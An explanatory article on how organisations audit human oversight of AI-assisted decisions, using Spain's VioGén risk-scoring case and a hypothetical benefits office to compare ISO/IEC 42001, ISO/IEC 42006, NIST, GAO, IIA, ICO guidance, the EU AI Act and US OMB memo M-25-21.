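# Regular audits of AI-assisted decisions and reviews of operator feedback

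## What an oversight audit of AI-assisted decisions is

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes or confirms after an AI system has given a score, a ranking or a recommendation. Benefits offices, hospitals, recruiters and police forces now make decisions this way. An oversight audit is a planned, documented examination of past AI-assisted decisions. Auditors select a number of cases and assess both the system's recommendation and the person's response to it against criteria they stated beforehand.

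### One decision in Spain

On the night of 11 January 2022 a Spanish police officer interviewed Lobna Hemid, whose husband had just beaten her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. The officer entered the answers to 35 yes-or-no questions into VioGén, the system with which most of Spain's police estimate how likely a man is to attack the same woman again. VioGén returned "low risk". Spanish police learn in training to overrule the score when the evidence points elsewhere, but here they accepted it, and Hemid went home with no further protection. Seven weeks later her husband killed her. (VioGén is a statistical scoring tool, and in 2024 officials were still exploring whether to add AI to it. For the officer at the desk the situation is much the same.)

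The New York Times, in *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), reconstructed the case and examined earlier ones like it. A Spanish judicial agency had reported that 55 of 98 women killed by current or former partners had risk scores of "negligible" or "low". Spain's interior ministry replied that this count doesn't give an accurate picture, because some of the killings happened more than a year after the first assessment and others were committed by a different partner. About 83% of all active cases in the system were classified as low risk, so even a tool that sorted cases fairly well could have given low scores to many of the women who were killed.

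The look-back also started from deaths and used scores without the files behind them. The police have not released the assessment that produced Hemid's score. Her neighbours told the Times that officers never interviewed them. Nobody questioned the administrators of her children's school either, who said they had seen signs of trouble. An oversight audit would begin with the answers the officer entered, the evidence the officer had or could have sought, and the reason for accepting the score. It would also include the cases of women who came to no harm. According to the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed*, nobody independent has audited VioGén with access to its data. Eticas, an organisation that studies the social effects of technology, offered in 2018 to carry out such an audit confidentially and for free, but the ministry did not agree. Eticas then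 used interviews and public records instead, and a ministry official dismissed the result because it lacked VioGén's data.

### The terms

The officer in this story is the operator, the person who receives the system's output and accepts, changes or rejects it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, uses a stricter definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where an operator has proper training and enough authority to override the system. The looser definition is better for auditing because auditors also need to find out whether staff have that training and authority.

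An override is a final decision that differs from the AI recommendation, and the override rate is the share of decisions that are overrides. Staff can have the authority to override for years without using it. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, describes this authority as the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output.

One reason they might not is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes it as over-reliance that can persist in the face of contradictory information, and experiments have found it in experienced radiologists as well as in novices. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats it together with complacency, the failure to monitor an automated process closely enough,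 and links complacency to situations where manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Laziness is therefore a poor explanation, and an auditor who suspects automation bias has to look at workload too. Agreement alone is not a symptom, because an operator may have checked the evidence before agreeing, and the record can look the same whether or not they did.

Records also leave out much of what operators know. An operator feedback review is a scheduled analysis of what operators report about the system, with a recorded response. A union of Spanish officers told the Times that agents in many provinces were overwhelmed, and that in some places a single officer had more than 100 victims to look after. An audit confined to risk scores and final decisions would miss this. A feedback review brings such information to the people who run the system and requires them to respond.

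### Four activities that resemble an audit

Developers test a system before deployment by running it on cases with known answers and counting its errors. This testing is necessary, but it usually leaves out the operators, so it cannot show how a caseworker will respond to the sixtieth recommendation of the day. EDPS also warns that an organisation may neglect testing because it relies on operators to catch errors.

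Continuous automated monitoring starts once the system is in use. Software counts recommendations and acceptances and alerts someone when a number leaves its usual range. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places this under "systemic oversight", where a designer might watch for model drift, a change in how well the model performs over time. Monitoring can cover every case, which audits seldom can, but it doesn't involve anyone reading the cases. If a dashboard shows that operators accept more recommendations than they did last year, someone still has to read cases to learn whether the system improved or the operators stopped checking its recommendations.

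An individual appeal begins when someone objects to a decision, and it can correct that decision. Courts can provide a similar remedy after harm has occurred. In 2016 a Spanish judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her "negligible" VioGén score among the reasons. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a verdict against the state. Appeals do not give a fair picture of all decisions, because the people who appeal select themselves. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an objection process by the number of objections, since people may not know the procedure or may fear that using it will hurt them. Some do not know there is anything to object to. The victims the Times interviewed rarely knew what part the algorithm had played in their cases. Auditors choose which cases to review,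 so they can include those nobody complained about.

The operator's own check of a live case is the activity most easily mistaken for an audit. Both involve a person examining an AI output, but the operator does so before the decision takes effect and can still stop it. EDPS therefore considers this the stage at which oversight can matter most. Auditors come later and examine the operator's conduct as well as the system's output. In a radiology example from Gaube and colleagues, a radiologist corrects the AI's reading of one patient's scan, while a senior radiologist audits diagnostic decisions. A second signature before a decision goes out (the "four-eyes principle") is still part of the live check, however senior the person who signs. The great weakness of an audit is that it comes late, and EDPS points out that the harm may have happened by the time a reviewer finds the error.

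### Why a person's presence settles so little

Organisations often respond to concerns about an AI system by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think this answer is close to worthless on its own. The phrase "human in the loop" leaves open what effect the person has on the decision and whether anyone has evidence of it.

EDPS defines "meaningful" and "effective" oversight, while stressing that its definitions are not a legal interpretation. Oversight is "meaningful" when a person's active involvement improves the quality of the system's decisions and is more than a formality or symbolic gesture. The person must have the power and position to monitor the system in substance. Oversight is "effective" when the involvement has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes by preventing or reducing harm, promoting fairness, and making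 decisions better, more reliable and more accountable. The definitions overlap, since both include improvement. Roughly, "meaningful" concerns the person's role and "effective" concerns its results, and an organisation chart that shows a human overseer is not evidence of either.

*Liable, but Not in Control* (Wagner, 2019) defines "quasi-automation" as the use of humans as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise fully automated system. Wagner gives seven criteria for recognising it. A system looks more like quasi-automation the less time, qualification and support its operators have, and the more they have to adapt to the system rather than the reverse. Heavy legal liability is also a warning sign, because it suggests that the organisation keeps the person there to take the blame. Operators also need all the relevant information and the authority to change the decision. As an example of limited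 time, Wagner cites a figure from Frontex, the EU's border agency, that a border guard has on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate.

Poland's employment service shows that formal authority to override an algorithm can be ineffective in practice. According to EDPS, between 2014 and 2019 an algorithm sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could override it, but they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI assurance in public services, adds that oversight also depends partly on which outputs reach a reviewer. If software decides which cases a person sees, even a competent reviewer cannot protect claimants whose cases are never sent for review.

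Under his criterion of authority, Wagner makes the more debatable claim that operators should regularly change decisions, not just be able to. If they disagree with the machine only very rarely, he argues, their agency is probably insufficient. VioGén looks bad by that test, since police accept its scores about 95% of the time. (Officials gave the Times that figure; EDPS credits it to an external audit and the BBC to a 2014 study.) Yet a careful operator will nearly always agree with a system that is nearly always right. EDPS grants that high agreement may reflect trust in the tool while still raising doubts about independent judgement, and *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* adds that a high correction rate does not prove good oversight either. Wagner's test is best taken as a reason to review case files, including those where operator and system agreed, because any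 rubber-stamping would be among them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for this purpose.

### An invented benefits office and three questions

A hypothetical benefits office decides 40,000 claims a quarter. An AI system recommends granting or refusing each claim. Operators accept the recommendation in 36,800 cases (92%) and override it in 3,200 (8%). For each case, the office records the AI output, the operator's action, the reason and any later outcome in a decision log.

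An excellent office and a terrible one could both produce these totals. To tell them apart, auditors can check whether the operators followed the procedure, whether the decisions were right, and whether the operators improved on the AI.

The question about procedure is the easiest to answer. Suppose the office's rules require operators to open the claimant's documents before confirming a recommendation and to write down a reason for each override. Auditors can check both against the log and the system's timestamps without judging who deserved a benefit. The danger is that an operator can pass without properly reviewing the case, since opening every document for two seconds complies with the rule as written. *LAAF* distinguishes ceremonial review, which amounts to a formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which someone actively questions the evidence and the reasoning.

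To find out whether a decision was right, auditors have to decide the case again. Their finding, the reference judgement, is the standard for both the AI output and the operator's decision. Later events are a poor substitute. Hemid's death proves that she was in danger, but whether the officer should have rated the danger higher depends on what the officer knew, or would have learned from a proper inquiry. Conversely, a benefits claimant who accepts a refusal without complaint may still have been entitled to the money. Reference judgements can also be wrong, so auditors need a way to find out how often theirs are.

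Organisations can easily overlook the separate question of whether operators improve on the AI. If the system is good, an operator who accepts every recommendation will usually be right but will have contributed nothing. An operator who overrides it often may correct some errors but also replace correct recommendations with wrong ones. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways oversight can work: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and "synergy", where person and system together do better than either alone. Synergy is not a safe assumption. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of over a hundred studies in which person and system together did worse than the better of the two alone.

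The three answers can differ within a single case. For example, the AI recommends refusing a claim because the claimant's income is too high, and the operator opens the documents, completes every step and confirms the refusal. The auditors then discover that the system counted one payslip twice. The operator followed the procedure, but the decision was wrong and the operator added nothing to the AI's recommendation. If another operator hurriedly confirms a correct recommendation without opening the documents, the claimant gets the right answer, but the auditors still record a breach. An operator who notices a double-counted payslip and overrides the refusal has improved on the AI in that case. To establish whether the operators as a group improve on the AI, auditors have to compare the errors that operators corrected with the errors they introduced across many cases.

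## Standards that describe how to audit AI systems

The published standards for auditing AI deal mostly with procedure. An auditor who follows them can establish whether an organisation has rules for using AI, has made someone responsible for them and checks that staff comply. Most of the standards do not cover whether a particular claimant should have received a benefit.

In a management-system audit, auditors check whether an organisation has policies and procedures for AI and whether people follow them, while in an oversight audit they reopen past cases. An organisation can pass one and fail the other. People easily confuse them because the best-known certificate for AI comes from a management-system audit.

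### ISO/IEC 42001

The central document is *Information technology* (2023), a voluntary technical standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. It contains requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, objectives and processes through which an organisation governs the AI it develops, supplies or uses. India adopted the text unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

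Clause 9.1, on monitoring, requires the organisation to determine what to measure, how to measure it, and when to measure and analyse the results. The methods must produce valid results, but the clause doesn't list what to measure. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that organisations are free to decide this. The invented benefits office could track how often its operators confirm a wrong refusal, or it could track little more than the number of days a claim takes. An auditor might object to the narrower tracking if the office's own risk assessment had named wrongful refusals as a risk, because clause 8.1 requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls work. If the risk assessment left them out, the auditor would have weaker grounds to object.

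Clause 9.2 requires internal audits "at planned intervals". Internal auditors must check whether the management system conforms to the standard and to the organisation's own requirements, and whether the organisation has implemented it effectively. The organisation draws up an audit programme that sets the frequency, methods and responsibilities, taking into account how important each process is and what earlier audits found. For each audit, it defines the objectives, criteria and scope, chooses auditors who can be objective and impartial, and reports the results to the relevant managers. Quarterly or annual audits could satisfy the clause, which does not require auditors to open any case files or specify how many they should open.

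In the benefits office, an internal auditor might check that operators have had training in the rule about opening documents, then compare twenty log entries with that rule. This would be a reasonable audit under clause 9.2, but the auditor would still not know whether any of the twenty claimants was entitled to the money.

Top management then reviews the whole system, also at planned intervals (clause 9.3). Managers have to consider the status of earlier actions, relevant changes inside and outside the organisation, changes in what interested parties need and expect, and trends in monitoring results, audit results and corrective actions. Operators' reports are not on this list. They might reach the meeting as the expectations of an interested party or as monitoring results, but an organisation that wants its managers to read them regularly would need to add them to the agenda.

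Clause 10.2 applies when there is a nonconformity, which is a failure to fulfil a requirement. The organisation must correct it and deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases, and later check whether its action worked. Suppose an operator refused a claim because the system had counted one payslip twice. If that refusal is a nonconformity, paying the claimant is not enough, because the office must also find out whether the system counted other people's payslips twice.

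However, a wrong decision is a nonconformity only if the office failed to meet a specific requirement. If the only relevant rule is that operators open the documents, and the operator opened them, the office met its requirement. An organisation that wants its internal auditors to treat wrong decisions as findings therefore needs its own requirement that decisions be correct.

### Oversight, logs and concerns in the annexes

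Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists reference controls. An organisation does not have to use all of them and can design its own. It records its choices, and its reasons for leaving any controls out, in a "statement of applicability".

Human oversight has no control of its own in this table, although Standards Australia's *Spotlight on*, a summary of the standard, lists it as one. It is covered in Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls. Under this guidance, the information an organisation gives users can include how and when to override the system, and its objectives for responsible use can include having human reviewers with the authority to override. The people who carry out oversight should be trained in their duties. Annex B also suggests testing whether people who make decisions based on AI outputs can interpret them adequately. This is good advice, but an organisation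 doesn't have to justify ignoring it, so an auditor would struggle to record a nonconformity on that ground alone.

The control on event logs (A.6.2.8) requires an organisation to decide when to keep logs, and at a minimum to keep them while the system is in use. The guidance gives examples of what to record, such as the time of each use, the data the system worked on and outputs outside the intended range. It doesn't mention the operator's action or the reason for it. A log built from these examples would help an engineer find a malfunction, but would be little help in finding out why an operator agreed with the system on a particular claim.

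Another control (A.3.3) calls for the organisation to set up a process for reporting concerns about its role with respect to an AI system. According to the guidance, the process should offer confidentiality or anonymity, be open to contract staff as well as employees, protect people from reprisals, and have qualified staff with the power to investigate. Reports should receive a response within an appropriate time. A separate control (A.8.3) gives outsiders a way to report adverse impacts, such as unfairness.

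A confidential reporting channel suits an employee who believes the organisation is doing something wrong, but it is less suited to routine observations. An operator who notices that the system misreads payslips from one local employer may never think of this as a "concern" to report confidentially. To collect such everyday observations, an organisation needs a feedback review, which the Annex A controls don't require.

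### Who checks the office, and who checks the checkers

ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits but does not explain how to conduct them. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), known as ISO 19011, describes the method. This fourth edition replaced the 2018 edition in May 2026, and the main changes concern remote auditing. The guidelines cover an audit from the first contact with an organisation to the follow-up after the report. In between, auditors check that the audit is feasible, review documents, write a plan, collect and verify information, and draw findings and conclusions from it. The principles of auditing include independence, confidentiality and reliance on evidence.

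ISO distinguishes audits by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself. In a second-party audit, it audits a supplier, as when the benefits office examines the company that sold it the AI system. Third-party audits include those for certification and those that a law or a regulator requires.

ISO 19011 covers audits of management systems, but ISO states that it can be used for other types of audit under certain conditions. Oversight auditors can use most of its method to review past decisions, since they also need a plan, verified evidence and a follow-up, but they have to supply their own criteria for a right decision.

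A certification body is an outside organisation that audits a management system and issues a certificate if the system conforms. ISO/IEC 17021-1 contains the general requirements for such bodies, whatever kind of management system they certify. ISO/IEC's *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42006, supplements these with requirements for AI. Accreditation bodies can use it to assess whether certification bodies are competent. The internal auditor checks the office against ISO/IEC 42001, the certification body checks it again from outside, and the accreditation body checks the certification body.

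Much of ISO/IEC 42006 concerns auditors' competence. An auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical experience in information technology or data protection and at least one year related to AI. The auditor also needs at least 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience of auditing management systems (ten audit days or three audits). A team leader must have experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Few people had this experience in 2025, so audits of information security systems can count instead for up to two years after the year of publication.

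These requirements are serious, but they mainly concern AI and auditing. The auditors must also know the terminology, processes and risks of the client's sector, which for the benefits office would mean a general understanding of benefits administration. Deciding whether a particular tenant's irregular earnings disqualify her from housing support takes a different skill. The requirement closest to individual cases is that the team can recognise signs of incidents with serious negative effects on people and trace them to the part of the management system that failed. This is useful after a visible harm, but a wrong refusal that the claimant accepted without complaint is unlikely to leave such a sign.

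To keep certification bodies independent, ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from consulting on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management for clients they certify. They also may not conduct those clients' internal audits, even if they call them inspections or assessments. The benefits office would therefore need someone other than its certification body to conduct the audits under clause 9.2.

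The auditors can also insist on seeing sensitive material. Before the audit, the certification body asks the client which information it can't make available, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work. If the body concludes that it can't audit the system adequately without that information, the audit can't take place until the client arranges access. This gives auditors more leverage to get access than Eticas had with VioGén. But having access to raw data doesn't mean that anyone will use it to judge decisions.

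### Certification, surveillance and recertification

Under the 2015 edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1, on which ISO/IEC 42006 builds, certification runs in a three-year cycle. The initial audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors review the documents and check whether the client is ready. In stage 2, they examine whether the client does what the documents describe, and how well it works. People who took no part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate.

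Surveillance audits follow at least once a calendar year, except in the year of recertification, and the first must take place within twelve months of the certification decision. They are smaller than the initial audit and don't have to cover the whole system each time. Before the certificate expires, a recertification audit covers the whole system again, including its performance over the certification cycle. Between scheduled audits, the certification body can conduct special audits, for example to investigate a complaint, and it can suspend or withdraw a certificate.

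Suppose the benefits office receives its certificate in March 2027. Auditors return by March 2028 and again in 2029, and the office has to complete recertification before March 2030. In those three years it decides 480,000 claims. This schedule is a reasonable way to check whether the office still holds its management reviews and closes its corrective actions. It is far too slow to catch a faulty software update that causes wrong refusals for six weeks, so the office needs its own monitoring to detect such faults.

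An annex to ISO/IEC 42006 governs how long an audit takes. In the final draft of January 2025, ISO/IEC listed the number of people involved in AI life cycle processes as one of the concepts for calculating audit time, along with factors that adjust the result and separate provisions for surveillance and recertification. If headcount is the starting point, two offices with the same number of staff would start from a similar number of auditor days even if one decided ten times as many claims. This makes sense for auditing an organisation, but an audit of decisions would also have to take the number of claims into account.

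### European and international work since 2025

CEN, the European standards committee, approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard on 13 March 2026 without modification. National standards bodies had until September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. A European Standard becomes a "harmonised standard" under EU law only if the European Commission requests it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Following the standard then creates a presumption of compliance with the corresponding legal duties, which CEN's approval alone does not create.

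CEN and its sister organisation CENELEC have been preparing separate standards for the EU's AI Act. In October 2025 they opened a public enquiry on one of these, prEN 18286, which covers the quality management system that the Act requires of providers, the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. A benefits office that buys and uses such a system is a deployer, so even the finished standard would mainly concern its supplier.

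ISO and IEC also have a project on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, whose working title describes it as guidance. It could give auditors better criteria for judging an oversight arrangement, but certification bodies cannot certify an organisation against guidance.

### Frameworks without a certificate

Three American frameworks cover similar topics but do not lead to a certificate. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. The framework lists outcomes for an organisation to achieve under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. Several directly concern operators. The organisation should define, assess and document its processes for human oversight. End users and affected communities should be able to report problems and appeal the system's outcomes, and the organisation should use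 these reports to evaluate the system. Its plans for monitoring after deployment should include ways to collect input from users and arrangements for appeal and override.

NIST's guidance on feedback goes further than ISO/IEC 42001, under which an organisation can have a channel for concerns without using the reports to evaluate the system. NIST also recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. However, it lets the organisation decide how often to carry out assessments, and doesn't specify a number of cases or an acceptable error rate. An organisation can also say it follows the framework without anyone checking.

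The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, designed its accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), with auditors in mind. The framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and for each practice it provides questions to ask the organisation and procedures for the auditor to follow. One practice under performance is to define procedures for human supervision of the system. Under monitoring, an agency should set the range of drift it will accept and document its monitoring results and any corrective action. An auditor new to the subject may find this the easiest of the frameworks to start from because it supplies the questions. Many of the procedures involve reviewing documents and interviewing officials, though, which are better ways to learn what an agency intends than what its operators do when they are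 busy.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, updated its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework* in 2024. The framework covers governance, management and internal audit, and assumes that managers run the daily controls while internal auditors independently assess whether those controls work. This division of labour suits the benefits office. Team leaders could review a few claims every week, and internal auditors could check whether these reviews ever change a decision. The auditors would settle how many claims to reopen and who has the expertise to decide them again.

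### The Information Commissioner's toolkit

*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, is the closest guidance to an oversight audit. It sets out expectations for organisations whose AI decisions involve human review, and it lists automation bias and a lack of interpretability as reasons such review can fail to be meaningful.

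The ICO expects an organisation to document a test plan and report the test results to senior management. The plan should state the criteria, the sampling method and sample size, the target accuracy, the acceptable tolerance, and the checks that show whether errors stay within that tolerance. None of the management-system clauses above requires figures such as a sample size or target accuracy.

Writing down a target makes an organisation decide how many errors it will accept, a choice it might prefer to avoid. Suppose the benefits office sets a target of 97% correct decisions and tolerates a shortfall of two percentage points. With 40,000 claims a quarter, it has accepted up to 2,000 wrong decisions before anyone has to act. That may be defensible if the old manual process was worse, but it may not be if nearly all of the 2,000 are people who wrongly lost their income, which a single accuracy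 rate wouldn't show. The ICO doesn't supply the figures, so the office has to justify its own.

The toolkit also calls for a log of each time a reviewer overrides the AI, with the reasons. On its own, this log would omit every claim on which the reviewer and the AI agreed. In a later, broader passage, the ICO expects organisations to log human review decisions, including what reviewers considered in reaching the final decision. An office that bases its log on this passage can audit agreements as well.

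ICO also expects reviewers to have suitable qualifications and training, a manageable caseload, and enough independence to influence decisions at senior level. The organisation should reflect this in job descriptions and reporting lines. The working conditions of Poland's employment advisers would not have met this standard. ICO also expects organisations to have a way to re-review and overturn decisions, for instance after discovering a "rogue" reviewer. Optional measures include a fallback if reviewers lose confidence in the system, and "mystery shopping", which tests reviewers with deliberately misleading information.

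The ICO uses "human review" both for the operator's check of a live decision and for the testing of the system's accuracy. An organisation could read this as permission to let the same people do both. Operators would then be judging their own errors, and any mistake they share with the system would count as a correct decision. The expectation that reviewers be independent suggests that the roles should be separate, but the toolkit doesn't explicitly say that operators can't judge their own past cases.

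### What a certificate implies about accuracy

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 can involve accuracy. The standard's definition of "performance" includes the results that an organisation achieves by using AI systems, and its definition of "effectiveness" includes how far the organisation achieves the results it planned. The organisation must monitor its AI objectives, which must be measurable where practicable. If the benefits office sets an objective that fewer than 2% of its refusals are wrong, it has to measure this, and a certification auditor can ask for the measurements. The guidance in Annex B also suggests setting acceptable error rates and using the performance of non-AI processes as context.

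But the office chooses its own objectives. A second office might aim to answer every claim within ten days and to train all its operators once a year. Both could earn the same certificate, although only the first measures how many of its refusals are wrong. Even at the first office, the certification auditor's job is to examine how the office measures errors. Unless the auditor also reopens refused claims, the audit doesn't independently check the 2% figure.

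ISO/IEC 42006 requires every certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. The office therefore can't use its management-system certificate to put a mark of conformity on its decision process. Such a mark would require a separate certification scheme for products, processes and services under ISO/IEC 17065. The management-system certificate can be part of the evidence for that certification.

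A certificate is therefore at most modest evidence that the organisation would notice a fall in accuracy, and only if it chose to measure accuracy. It is not evidence that decisions are accurate. Anyone who wants to rely on a certificate should ask for the organisation's AI objectives, its latest monitoring results and an explanation of how it determined which decisions were right. The certificate must identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, so they can also ask which controls the organisation left out.

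| Document | Subject of the audit or assessment | Who carries it out | Frequency | Re-examination of individual decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 9.2 | The organisation's AI management system | Impartial auditors whom the organisation selects | Planned intervals that the organisation sets | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 with ISO/IEC 42006 | The AI management system of an organisation that seeks or holds a certificate | An independent certification body | Initial audit in two stages, surveillance at least yearly, recertification every three years | Not required; auditors may open case files to check procedure |
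| ISO 19011 | Any management system | Internal auditors, customers or other outside auditors | Set in the audit programme | Only if the audit criteria call for it |
| NIST framework | An organisation's handling of AI risks | The organisation, with independent assessors or internal experts outside the development team | Set by the organisation | Not required; appeals and user reports feed into evaluation |
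| GAO framework | Federal agencies and other bodies that use AI | GAO or other auditors | No fixed interval | Not required |
| IIA framework | An organisation's governance and management of AI | Its internal audit department | Set in the internal audit plan | Left to the auditors |
| ICO toolkit | AI decisions with human review | The organisation's reviewers, or a third party it hires | "Regular", with no fixed interval | Yes, through tests on a documented sample |

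## Laws and government rules that require review

ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework are voluntary, but there are also binding rules, some of which have yet to take effect. The invented benefits office would fall under them if it were in the EU, the US federal government or the UK, because authorities in all three treat decisions about benefits as serious. The rules require organisations to monitor their AI systems or to give people a real part in the decisions. They don't specify how many of its 40,000 quarterly claims the office must reopen.

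### The EU AI Act

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to assess whether people are entitled to essential benefits. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate. An EU benefits office could use the extra time to work on its decision log.

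The Act doesn't guarantee that the log will contain what a reviewer needs. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, and these include the identity of the people who verified the match. A supplier of benefits software could plausibly comply with a log that records recommendations and times but omits the operator's action and the reason for it. The office would have to add those itself.

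Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (which the article names), interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in a particular case, and stop the system. However, an operator who is aware of automation bias can still confirm recommendations without reading them, and the article doesn't require anyone to test whether operators catch errors.

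The rule for remote biometric identification is stricter. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, except in some police and border uses. This is still a check made at the time of the decision, and auditors would want to know whether the second person ever disagrees with the first.

The office's own duties are in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must monitor the system according to the instructions for use. The provider writes those instructions, so the amount of review required depends heavily on the provider. If the instructions require the office to compare a monthly sample of refusals with the claimants' documents, the office has to do it. If they require it only to watch for error messages, an inspector would find it harder to argue that the office should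 have reopened any claims. The office must also inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use if it has reason to think that the system poses a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. A quarterly audit fits within that minimum, but a yearly one may not. If the office deletes logs after six months and audits all of 2028 in January 2029, it will have lost the logs for about 80,000 claims from the first half of 2028.

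Under the amended text in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the Act, providers must also "actively and systematically collect, document and analyse" data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime. They use the data to evaluate whether a system still meets the Act's requirements. This could be valuable because a provider can see patterns that no single customer can. For example, a system that counts payslips twice in one office may well do so in others.

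The rules are weak on how the supplier gets monitoring data. Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and under Article 26, deployers must inform providers "where relevant". Neither article expressly requires the office to regularly send its supplier a record of overrides and the reasons for them, so the two should settle this in their contract. The monitoring duty also doesn't cover sensitive operational data of law-enforcement authorities, so an outside supplier of a tool like VioGén might never see the case files that would show where the tool's scores went wrong.

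Each provider must base its monitoring on a written plan. The original Act called for a binding implementing act with a template for these plans by February 2026. The amended Article 72 calls for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for benefits systems. Providers using the template might need to state sample sizes or acceptable error rates, but they would be freer to depart from guidance than from an implementing act.

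### US federal agencies

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) set minimum practices for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Vought issued the memorandum, M-25-21, as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies on the president's behalf.

Under the memorandum, AI is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, people's civil rights, safety or access to government services. Having a person make the final decision does not exempt a system. Agencies must also presume that certain listed uses are high-impact, including deciding on requests for critical federal benefits.

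For these uses, agencies must follow seven practices:

1. Before deployment, they test the system and "prepare risk mitigation plans that reflect expected real-world outcomes".
2. They complete an impact assessment before deployment and update it "periodically and throughout the AI's lifecycle, as appropriate". Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the system must review the assessment.
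3. They conduct "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible", to identify adverse impacts.
4. They ensure "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators".
5. They ensure "human oversight, intervention, and accountability suitable for high-impact use cases".
6. They give people affected by decisions "access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal", when appropriate.
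7. They let "end users and the public" submit feedback, where appropriate, and "use such feedback to inform agency decision-making regarding the AI".

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had implemented these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must safely discontinue it.

The third practice, ongoing monitoring, looks most like an oversight audit, but it applies to the "use case", which for a federal benefits office would be the whole arrangement in which AI recommends and operators decide. The office could reopen 400 claims every quarter. It could also have a committee look at a dashboard twice a year and call that periodic human review, since the memorandum doesn't define "periodic". The memorandum requires an independent reviewer only for the impact assessment, so agencies may leave ongoing monitoring to the people who run the system.

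The memorandum comes closest to calling for a test of operators in the fourth practice, which uses the word "assessment". An agency could read that word as a reason to place test cases with known errors among real work. A multiple-choice quiz at the end of a training course would probably also count as an assessment, although it would show only that operators know they should check for errors.

The feedback practice is stronger because it requires agencies to use the feedback they collect. But Vought doesn't define "end users", and the methods he recommends mostly suit the public: requests for comments, hearings, and surveys after a transaction. Only usability testing, which involves watching people use the system, would clearly include caseworkers. An agency could survey claimants, never ask its operators anything, and still argue that it had complied.

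Agencies can also avoid these requirements in several ways. *Memo 25-21* (2025), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policies, requires each agency's Chief AI Officer to set up processes to monitor and evaluate high-impact systems. The officer can waive a practice by determining in writing that following it would increase risks overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, recertify it every year, and, as far as the law allows, publish a summary. Small, short pilot programmes are exempt if the officer certifies them. Software that runs only on rules written by people doesn't count as AI, so an agency could automate refusals with a crude set of rules without having to meet any of these requirements.

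An agency can also argue that its AI is not a "principal basis" for decisions because operators decide from the documents. An audit can check whether they do. If operators confirm recommendations without opening the documents, the argument fails, regardless of the office's procedures. The memorandum requires the agency to put its reasoning in writing and publish a summary, but not to test the claim against case files. Members of the public can't enforce the memorandum, since it creates no rights for them.

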